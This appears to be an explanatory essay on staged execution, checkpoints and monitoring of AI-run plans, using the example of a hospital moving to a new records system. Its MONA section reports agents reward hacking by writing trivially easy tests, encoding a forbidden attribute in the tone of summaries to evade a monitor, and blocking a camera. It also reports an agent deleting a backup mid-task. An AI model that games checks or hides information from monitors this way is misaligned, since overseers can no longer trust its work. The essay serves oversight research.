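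Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to rely on.

Their suggestion for modelling people may be more useful to the hospital. The model can list everything a nurse might do, instead of predicting what she will do, and the plan has to be safe in every case. If the list includes both waiting for the screen and noting doses on paper, the proposer has to find a plan that works either way, perhaps by requiring nurses to check the screen and the paper notes before giving a painkiller. The director no longer has to decide whose forecast about slow screens is right. But a longer list rules out more plans, and if it includes nurses who check neither record, there may be no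 plan that passes.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

ARIA, a British public research agency, has funded work towards this kind of guarantee since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had dropped a plan to fund a team to build specialised AI for this work, because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In January 2026, Dalrymple warned that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

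In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the ARIA programme's new director, set out its revised plan in May 2026. ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools that general AI models can use to write and check proofs. It had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so before the programme ends in late 2027, it aims to make society more resilient instead.

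ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA has also shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity. It had originally planned to demonstrate safety guarantees in systems that combine software with physical equipment. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Dalrymple cited urgency and the faster feedback in information technology as reasons for the change. Software also suits formal checking because engineers can specify what a program should do far more precisely than anyone can specify how a hospital ward behaves.

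As AI systems produce more proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. He wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Critics should probably focus on the specifications and assumptions too, since, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof.

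## Does carrying out a plan in stages make it easier to judge?

A simulation of the records move includes the night nurses' shared login only if someone thinks to add it, but a real ward already has it. The director could therefore move one ward first and decide about the other nine after seeing how it goes. This is *staged execution*, in which people carry out a plan in parts and use what each part reveals to decide whether to continue.

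Staging replaces some predictions with observations. If the proposer expects nurses to enter doses at the bedside and the critic doesn't, the hospital can count how many doses are entered there during two weeks on one ward. Staging also makes the critic's job easier, because the critic only has to say what will go wrong on the first ward if the objection is right, rather than persuade the director that the whole move will fail. The objection should also influence the choice of ward. A trial on a day unit with keen staff and no night shift wouldn't show whether the shared login is a problem.

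### What a one-ward pilot is worth

Suppose the full move depends on a key assumption that has a 60% chance of holding. The move gains 100 if the assumption holds and loses 150 if it doesn't. A one-ward pilot loses 5, partly because the pharmacy has to work with two systems during it. If the pilot exposes a flaw, the hospital stops.

| What the hospital does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Makes the full move at once | $0.6\times100-0.4\times150=0$ |
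| Runs a pilot that always exposes the flaw | $0.6\times100-5=55$ |
| Runs a pilot that exposes it half the time | $0.6\times100-0.2\times150-5=25$ |
| Runs a pilot that can't expose it | $0-5=-5$ |

So the value of staging depends mainly on whether the flaw can appear early. More generally, if the pilot exposes a real flaw with probability $d$ and wrongly stops a sound move with probability $f$, it is worth

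$$60(d-f)-5.$$

Even a fairly poor pilot is worth running here, since $d$, the share of flaws it catches, only has to exceed $f$, the share of sound moves it stops, by about 8 percentage points. But false alarms reduce a pilot's value as much as misses do. A pilot that catches every flaw but stops half of all sound moves is worth 25, the same as one that misses half the flaws and stops no sound moves.

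A pilot is worth less when the director is already confident in the assumption. If the director is 97% sure, the full move is worth 92.5 without a pilot and 92 with a perfect one. A pilot is also worth less when stopping is expensive. If the hospital would owe the supplier 100 for pulling out after the pilot, a perfect pilot is worth only 15.

### Clinical trials and software releases

Medicine has the best-known system of staged execution. As *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes it, phase I generally gives rising doses to a few healthy volunteers to see whether a drug is safe. Phase II tries it on small groups of patients to see whether it works and at what dose, and phase III tests the chosen dose in larger trials. The success rates below, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

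| Stage | Share that pass | Left out of 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

By these figures, about 93% of failures happen before phase III, the stage with the largest trials. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so some of these failures aren't evidence about the drug itself. The overall rate of 6.7% is also uncertain. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier estimates partly for biases in the phase-by-phase method. Norstella reports that the overall rate has declined steadily, while the health data company IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates are stable.

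Passing one phase of trials shows only that a drug meets that phase's tests. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that drugs discovered with AI complete phase I nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40% to 65% historically, but succeed in phase II only about 40% of the time, which is typical. One explanation is that most of these drugs target well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. The sample is small, since only 75 such drugs entered trials between 2015 and 2023. In Norstella's figures, nearly half the drugs that pass the small trials of phases I and II still fail in phase III.

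Each phase also has rules for stopping. In phase I, researchers stop raising the dose when too many volunteers have serious side effects. In many later trials, an independent committee reviews the results during the trial and can recommend ending it if the drug is doing harm or is unlikely to prove useful. Researchers set the thresholds beforehand because checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If they test a useless drug at the usual 5% threshold at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference at least once.

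Software companies can release a new version in stages, first to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If errors among the first group exceed a set limit, a program can automatically return those users to the old version. With a million users, the first group has 10,000 people. A bug that affects 1 user in 1,000 will affect about ten of them, but one that affects 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in that group.

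A software company can often undo a release within minutes, and it has 99% of its users on the old version for comparison. Drug researchers may wait years for a result, and they can't undo harm to a volunteer. The hospital's pilot falls in between. The ward can go back to the old system as long as that system is still running, but doing so can't undo a double dose that a patient has already received.

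### Flaws that a pilot can't expose

Some problems arise only at full scale. Suppose the new system can answer 105 requests a minute and each ward sends 10. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time in seconds with $k$ wards connected is

$$\frac{60}{105-10k}.$$

That gives 0.6 seconds for one ward and 1.1 for five, but 12 for all ten, which is more than the 10 extra seconds per dose that the nurses can spare. Even a pilot in half the hospital would not reveal the problem. A critic who suspects it should ask for a test in which a program sends the system as many requests as ten wards would.

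Other harms happen too late to show up in a pilot. If the clean-up in step 4 deletes an allergy from a patient's record, the mistake can't hurt the patient until they come back. If patients return once every two years on average, only about 4% of those affected would return during a one-month pilot, and not all of them would need the drug they're allergic to. Comparing a sample of old and new records by hand would be quicker than running a longer pilot.

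A pilot also can't test an irreversible step without taking it. Examples are shutting down the old system and merging records without keeping the originals. The proposer can sometimes make such a step reversible, for instance by keeping the old system readable for a year, or can at least put it after the steps most likely to reveal a flaw. The records plan leaves the shutdown until step 20, but the hospital signs the supplier's contract before testing anything.

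People may also behave differently once they know about the plan. A supplier who knows that a large contract depends on one ward has a strong reason to send its best engineers there, and they won't be available for the other nine. The nurses on the pilot ward may enter every dose on time because the director is watching. The database engineer may start looking for another job when the hospital announces that the old system is closing. An AI agent that carries out the plan could also behave differently if it can tell a pilot from the full move. In these cases, a successful first stage is weaker evidence than it seems, and a larger pilot wouldn't necessarily help.

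### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a general form of this problem. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In month two, the hospital could still change its plans fairly cheaply but would have little evidence that it should. By month nine it would have plenty of evidence, but it would already have trained 1,200 nurses on the new system and would have no old system to go back to.

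Staging can ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner, but only for flaws that appear at a small scale. Collingridge put much of the emphasis on keeping the cost of later changes low. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and inexpensive to correct. When the cost of correction was unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in cases including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

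Collingridge would probably have objected to the pilot calculation, because he thought that putting probabilities on ignorance was deeply misleading. The objection has some force, because nobody at the hospital could defend 60% against 50%, and at 50% the full move loses 25 on average. The director also can't easily estimate how often a pilot would expose a flaw that nobody has thought of. The calculation is more useful for showing what matters, such as the cost of pulling out, than for its exact results. Collingridge's advice to keep that cost low doesn't require probabilities.

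### Do people stop when a stage goes badly?

A pilot is useful only if the director acts on bad results. Researchers use the term *escalation of commitment* for the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first \$10 million, while others inherited a predecessor's choice. All of them then learned how that division had done and divided another \$20 million between the two. The students gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

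Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave 365 people the same story in Polish. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Staw's students had also written a short justification of their choice, which may have strengthened their commitment, but the 2021 study left out this step. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's finding.

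In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people played 100 rounds of a poker-like game against a computer for real money. They were more likely to keep betting after bets they had made themselves than after bets the computer had made for them.

Good evidence also supports the related *sunk-cost effect*, in which people continue with a plan because of what they have already spent on it. The effect averages about half a standard deviation across 100 measurements, although most of those measurements come from hypothetical scenarios. So people probably continue failing plans too often, but it's less clear how much of this comes from feeling responsible for the original choice.

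Continuing a disappointing plan isn't always a mistake. Suppose a hospital project costs 80 and returns 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. Starting it makes sense only if its chance of success is above 80%. Once the hospital has spent 60, only 20 is left to pay, so finishing makes sense at any chance above 20%. A director who continues with a 40% chance of success is therefore making the right decision, though an observer might call it escalation.

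### Escalation in AI systems

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. Working alone, the model behaved more sensibly than Staw's students. When the division it had chosen did badly, it gave that division an average of \$4.65 million of the \$20 million, compared with \$14.41 million when the division did well.

But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. If this holds for newer models, a director shouldn't let a group of AI agents decide among themselves whether to continue a plan. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it gave that division an average of 69% of the money. The story also tied the executive's stock options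 to the division, so some of this may have been self-interest.

Newer agents differ widely in how readily they give up. *RoboARC* (2026) tested agents on physical puzzles with robots. The two that solved the most, Astra and Sol, used up their budget in over 80% of their failed runs. Opus 5.5, DeepSeek and GLM gave up in 54% to 86% of theirs, most often saying time was running out. Persistence seems harmless when a failed attempt only uses up the budget, but an agent that keeps trying to connect a live pharmacy system could do damage with each attempt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies coding agents, therefore counts two separate failures: stopping before gathering enough evidence or attempting a recovery, and continuing after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help.

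### Stopping rules fixed in advance

The usual remedy is to decide before starting what result would stop the plan. The proposer predicted that nurses would enter 95% of doses at the bedside, and the critic predicted 40%. The director could announce that the other nine wards will wait if the pilot ward is below 80% in its second week. Both sides can accept that limit before either knows the result. If the limit were set afterwards, the proposer could easily argue that 65% is encouraging for a new system.

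In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing commitment to losing projects. Setting minimum targets in advance and making failure less threatening to the person in charge were among the most effective.

For AI agents, a written rule may not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small language models identified a tool's results as useless but kept querying it. Telling them when to stop mostly didn't help, although one model followed the rule part of the time. The paper recommends having the software around the model count consecutive useless results and enforce the stop. Larger models may follow instructions better, but enforcement takes little effort. A hospital can apply the same principle through a supplier contract that releases payment for the other nine wards only after the pilot meets its target, which makes it easier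 for the director to stop if the pilot falls short.

Stopping rules also have problems. A flu outbreak in the second week could push a sound plan below the limit. Letting the director waive the rule in such cases would also make it possible to waive it for bad reasons. The hospital could instead give the decision to someone other than the person who approved the plan. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this approach in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But someone with no stake in the earlier decision may stop a good plan too early. In the poker experiments, such people were more likely to abandon a good hand too early.

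Stopping can also damage a manager's reputation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that observers place more trust in decision makers who stick with a failing course of action. A ward manager who expects blame for a failed pilot may count a dose entered at the end of the shift as one entered at the bedside, so the hospital would do better to take the figures from the system's timestamps.

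### Small steps and goals they can't reach

In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued for planning this way in general. As Genus and Stirling describe it, he favoured relatively small changes to what already exists, with the people affected continually adjusting to one another. He thought this would prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, and that many small changes could still add up to a large one. Working this way would make the records plan less dependent on anyone's nine-month forecast. If the night nurses have a say after the first ward, they can mention the shared login before it locks out anyone else.

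Collingridge went further and argued that people should avoid decisions they can't take incrementally. Genus and Stirling see a difficulty with this, because problems such as climate change seem to need large, urgent changes. They suggest that small steps may sometimes combine into radical change, but accept that this doesn't remove the difficulty.

Small steps can also lead through a state worse than either the start or the finish. Suppose patients are equally likely to transfer between any two of the ten wards. With one ward on the new system, 20% of transfers cross between systems. With five wards on each, 56% do, and each crossing could lose an allergy record or repeat a dose. A director who judged each step by its immediate results might stop at the third ward, even if the completed move would be safer than the old system. A stopping rule for a staged plan therefore has to allow for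 the problems expected midway.

Some changes can't be made in stages. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one morning in September 1967, because no town could safely switch while the roads around it stayed on the left. Planners can still stage the preparations for such a change. Before its switch-over weekend, the hospital could copy the records to a test system, rehearse the weekend with real staff and time every step. The rehearsal would show whether the pharmacists can check 400 drug lists by Sunday night, but not how tired nurses on ten wards will manage on Monday morning.

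## What can a reviewer catch at checkpoints during execution?

In a two-week pilot, the director makes one decision, at the end. If an AI agent does the data work for that ward, it may take thousands of actions before then, such as merging duplicate records and copying files. The hospital can step in sooner by adding *checkpoints*, where execution pauses until a reviewer lets it continue, changes it or stops it. The reviewer can look at work the agent has already done, and so can check more objections than when the plan was only a document. But half-finished work can be hard to judge, and people who have to approve many things may stop looking closely.

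### Where developers put checkpoints

People can approve an agent's written plan before it starts, approve risky actions before it takes them, or inspect its results along the way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve every action unless they change the default settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see its customers' whole systems.

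GitLab, which makes software development tools, recommends putting the main checkpoint on the plan. Once an agent has written the code, it has settled on an approach and a set of assumptions. A reviewer may then catch mistakes in the code but will rarely reverse a bad plan. GitLab wants a person to set the acceptance criteria and edge cases first, so the reviewer has something concrete to check the code against. It recommends light checks on reversible work, because teams find ways around checks that slow everything down. It also advises teams to decide in advance whom to notify when an agent oversteps a limit, how to pause its access, and how to tighten the limit before work resumes.

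GitLab gives no measurements to support this, but it seems sensible for software, where people can often see from a plan whether the approach is wrong. It works less well for the records move, because much of that plan is predictions that nobody can check in month one. GitLab wants the later review mainly to confirm that the agent carried out the approved plan. An agent could follow the records plan exactly and still lock out the night nurses, so the hospital's reviewers also need to check whether the plan still makes sense.

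### How often to pause

Suppose an agent merges duplicate records in batches. A review takes an hour, 2% of batches introduce a flaw such as a bad matching rule, and each batch the agent processes with that flaw takes an hour to repair. More generally, let a review cost $c$, let flaws arise at rate $r$ per step, and let each step with an undetected flaw cost $d$. If a reviewer checks every $n$ steps and always finds the flaw, it lasts about $n/2$ steps on average. The cost per step is then

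$$\frac{c}{n}+\frac{rdn}{2}.$$

Longer intervals reduce the cost of reviewing but increase the cost of flaws. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{rd}}.$$

With $c=1$, $r=0.02$ and $d=1$, the best interval is 10 batches, for a total of 0.2 hours per batch. The hospital doesn't need to match this interval exactly, since reviewing every 5 or every 20 batches would raise the total only to 0.25 hours per batch.

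Reviewers also miss flaws. If each review catches a given flaw with probability $p$, finding it takes $1/p$ reviews on average, so the flaw lasts about $n(1/p-1/2)$ steps. When each review catches half the flaws present, the best interval between reviews falls to about 6 batches, and the total time rises to about 0.35 hours per batch.

This assumes that a reviewer who misses a flaw once has a fresh chance of catching it next time. That is reasonable if the reviewer was in a hurry. But a clerk who doesn't realise that two patients can share a name and a date of birth will probably approve the same bad merge at every review. A reviewer with different knowledge would help more than a shorter interval between reviews.

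### Damage that a later review can't undo

The formula also assumes that damage builds up gradually and stops when someone finds the flaw. Suppose the agent instead deletes the original records after each merge. If a merge was wrong, the hospital loses the information immediately, and a review one batch later is no better than a review 50 batches later. Only a review before the deletion can help. It is worth doing if

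$$qpD>c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $p$ the chance that the reviewer notices, and $D$ the damage. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer notices half of the wrong ones, and a wrong deletion costs 10,000 hours of work, each review saves five hours on average and takes one.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. The deletion might have been fine an hour later. A reviewer could have stopped it by asking whether the transfer was complete, but would have approved it after checking only that it was in the plan.

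Pausing for review before every irreversible action may be practical. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share could be much higher in a hospital, though, since almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. Anthropic also classified each action separately, so it couldn't identify actions that were irreversible only in combination. Reversible changes can also have irreversible effects, since restoring a patient's record doesn't undo a dose that a nurse has already given.

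### People who trusted flawed plans

Reviewing the plan first helps only if people can tell good plans from bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, in a simulation of six everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before execution, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

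The researchers chose three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. The trust figures below are for the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, and the success rates are for the group that couldn't intervene at all.

| Task | Plan | Users who trusted it | Correct outcomes without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
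| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Users trusted the plans about equally, whether they nearly always worked or never did. Only 3% to 21% of them distrusted a flawed plan. Trusting the flawed plan in the credit card task was less of a mistake, because it usually led to the right outcome. The clearest mistake was in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one transaction. At least 80% of users trusted this plan, even though the tutorial had explained the limit.

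Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, success fell from around 90% to between 75% and 82%.

Approving individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. That plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users could correct its actions, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 23%, but most users still didn't fix the problem. Across all six tasks, users who could intervene at both stages got the right outcome 56% of the time, compared with 54% for users who couldn't intervene at all.

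GPT-3.5 is now very old. The participants were online workers with little at stake, so a ward manager reviewing a plan for her own ward would probably be more careful. The study still supports checking both the plan and its execution. Only 1.8% of the plans with the lowest quality ratings succeeded, but about a third of the plans with the highest rating also failed, because the assistant carried them out badly.

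### How people supervise Claude Code

People who use agents every day seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

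Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether these users catch as many mistakes this way. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

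The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, but an agent that wrongly assumes every nurse has her own login has no reason to ask about it.

Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. So the longest plans, which are the hardest to judge in advance, may also get the least supervision per step.

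### Approval fatigue and gradual drift

Asking for approval too often can make reviews worse. Suppose a clerk who reviews every tenth batch catches 90% of the flaws, but a clerk who has to approve every batch starts clicking "yes" out of habit and catches only 10%. By the earlier formula, a flaw lasts about 6 batches in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Reviewing every batch would find flaws sooner only if the clerk still caught more than about 15% of them.

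These catch rates are invented, but they illustrate a problem with the review formula. Under the formula, reviews become more frequent when reviewers miss more flaws, which is the wrong response if they are missing flaws because they have too many reviews.

Some flaws also grow too slowly for a reviewer to notice at any one checkpoint. Suppose 1% of the agent's merges are wrong in the first batch the clerk reviews, and the clerk accepts each later batch if its error rate is at most half a percentage point above the previous batch's. After ten more reviews, the clerk could be accepting batches with a 6% error rate.

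*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists quiet drift away from the original goal as a typical failure of agents on long tasks. It also finds that a single pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues, who described the deleted backup, examined more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude families. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, came to dominate. An AI judge classified the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts on only 40 runs, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

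The hospital can guard against drift by comparing each batch with the limits in the original plan instead of with the previous batch. It can also repeat the same test at every checkpoint. For instance, it could reuse the allergy clinic's 50 confirmed patients, checking that their allergies still appear after each round of merging. That would reveal widespread damage to allergy records, but would miss drift in anything the test doesn't cover.

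### Training an agent on approval of each step

Developers can also use step-by-step approval during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward over a whole task, so it may learn to take an early step mainly to make a later reward easier to get, even if each step looks harmless. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a way to remove the incentive for it.

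At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, an ordinary agent learns to maximise

$$r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T,$$

leaving aside any discount for later rewards. In MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), it learns to maximise only

$$r_i+A_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $A_i$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to. It has no incentive to prepare a trick for a later step unless the preparation itself looks valuable to the overseer.

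Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned a high measured reward even though its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

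In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The training data was designed so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

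The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data for one version of this experiment that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. The MONA agent had an ideal overseer and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced that overseer with a learned one, the best version still didn't cheat but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so a learned overseer might do much better with more training.

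MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. MONA also limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have discouraged it. Because of this limitation, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking.

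For a plan like the records move, the overseer's mistakes may matter as much as this lost performance. If the overseer wrongly believes that nurses will wait for a slow screen, MONA will reward steps that depend on nurses waiting. Real outcomes could correct that belief, but rewarding the agent for them can restore the incentive to cheat. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task, and the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

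This is a problem for Liang and colleagues' idea of having people rate advice after seeing simulated results. Such ratings can reward an agent for a series of steps that produces good-looking results in a way nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have reviewers give approval without considering outcomes, and deal with single-step deception in other ways.

### Judging a run before it ends

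Checkpoints would be much more useful if a reviewer could tell halfway through whether an agent was going to fail. Researchers often measure how well a monitor predicts failure using AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Published monitors often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

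*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. In one example, an agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that always rated the harder task as riskier would score 0.90 across the 20 runs without looking at any of them, but only 0.5 among attempts at the same task.

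When the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, which is close to chance. In one large set of coding runs, a monitor was still at chance after 20 turns, though prediction improved later in some other runs. Monitoring also worked better for weaker models. Across 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This kind of monitoring may therefore become less useful as agents improve, although the models differed in ways other than strength.

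In simulations based on one set of recorded runs, stopping runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when the monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 on attempts at the same task. A hospital that only wants to decide when a person should check a run could use a weaker signal, because an unnecessary check does much less harm than abandoning a good run. But a score of 0.55 is barely better than choosing moments at random.

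*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations could predict failure from the first round of a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested activations from two other models on programming tasks and got average scores of only about 0.51 on attempts at the same task. They suggest that such early predictions may mostly reflect how hard the task is. But they didn't repeat the original experiment, so the disagreement could also come from the different tasks.

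An agent's own confidence isn't much help early on either. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their confidence after every step of difficult research questions. Halfway through, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Neither these ratings nor any other signal the researchers tested scored above 0.60 on average at that point. At the end, the confidence ratings scored 0.85.

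The researchers think this happens largely because agents often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. A low rating may apply to a search that the agent is about to abandon, so it is weak evidence about the final answer. Letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it partway. A hospital could restart a search for suppliers this way, but not the switch-over weekend.

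Confidence halfway through was more informative for command-line tasks, where it scored between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest this is because command-line actions have lasting effects, so early mistakes are harder to recover from. Moving the records is more like those tasks than like a web search, which is mildly encouraging. But these scores compare runs on different tasks, so part of the difference may again come from task difficulty.

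A monitor trained on failed runs may also learn to treat every step in them as a sign of failure, which leads to false alarms. If an agent makes its fatal mistake at step 30, its first 29 steps may have been good. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by training monitors to look for the first serious error that the agent doesn't correct. Human reviewers can usefully look for the same thing, because it is easier to check whether the allergy records are already wrong than whether the whole move will succeed.

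Reviewers could read the agent's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

It is easier to predict which tasks will cause trouble than which attempts will fail. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, choosing tasks by their difficulty and cost solved up to 3.5 times as many as working through them in turn. Adding an early monitor to this selection brought no benefit. Likewise, if other hospitals have had the most trouble merging records and connecting the pharmacy, the hospital should schedule careful reviews of those steps from the start instead of waiting for an agent to show signs of failing.
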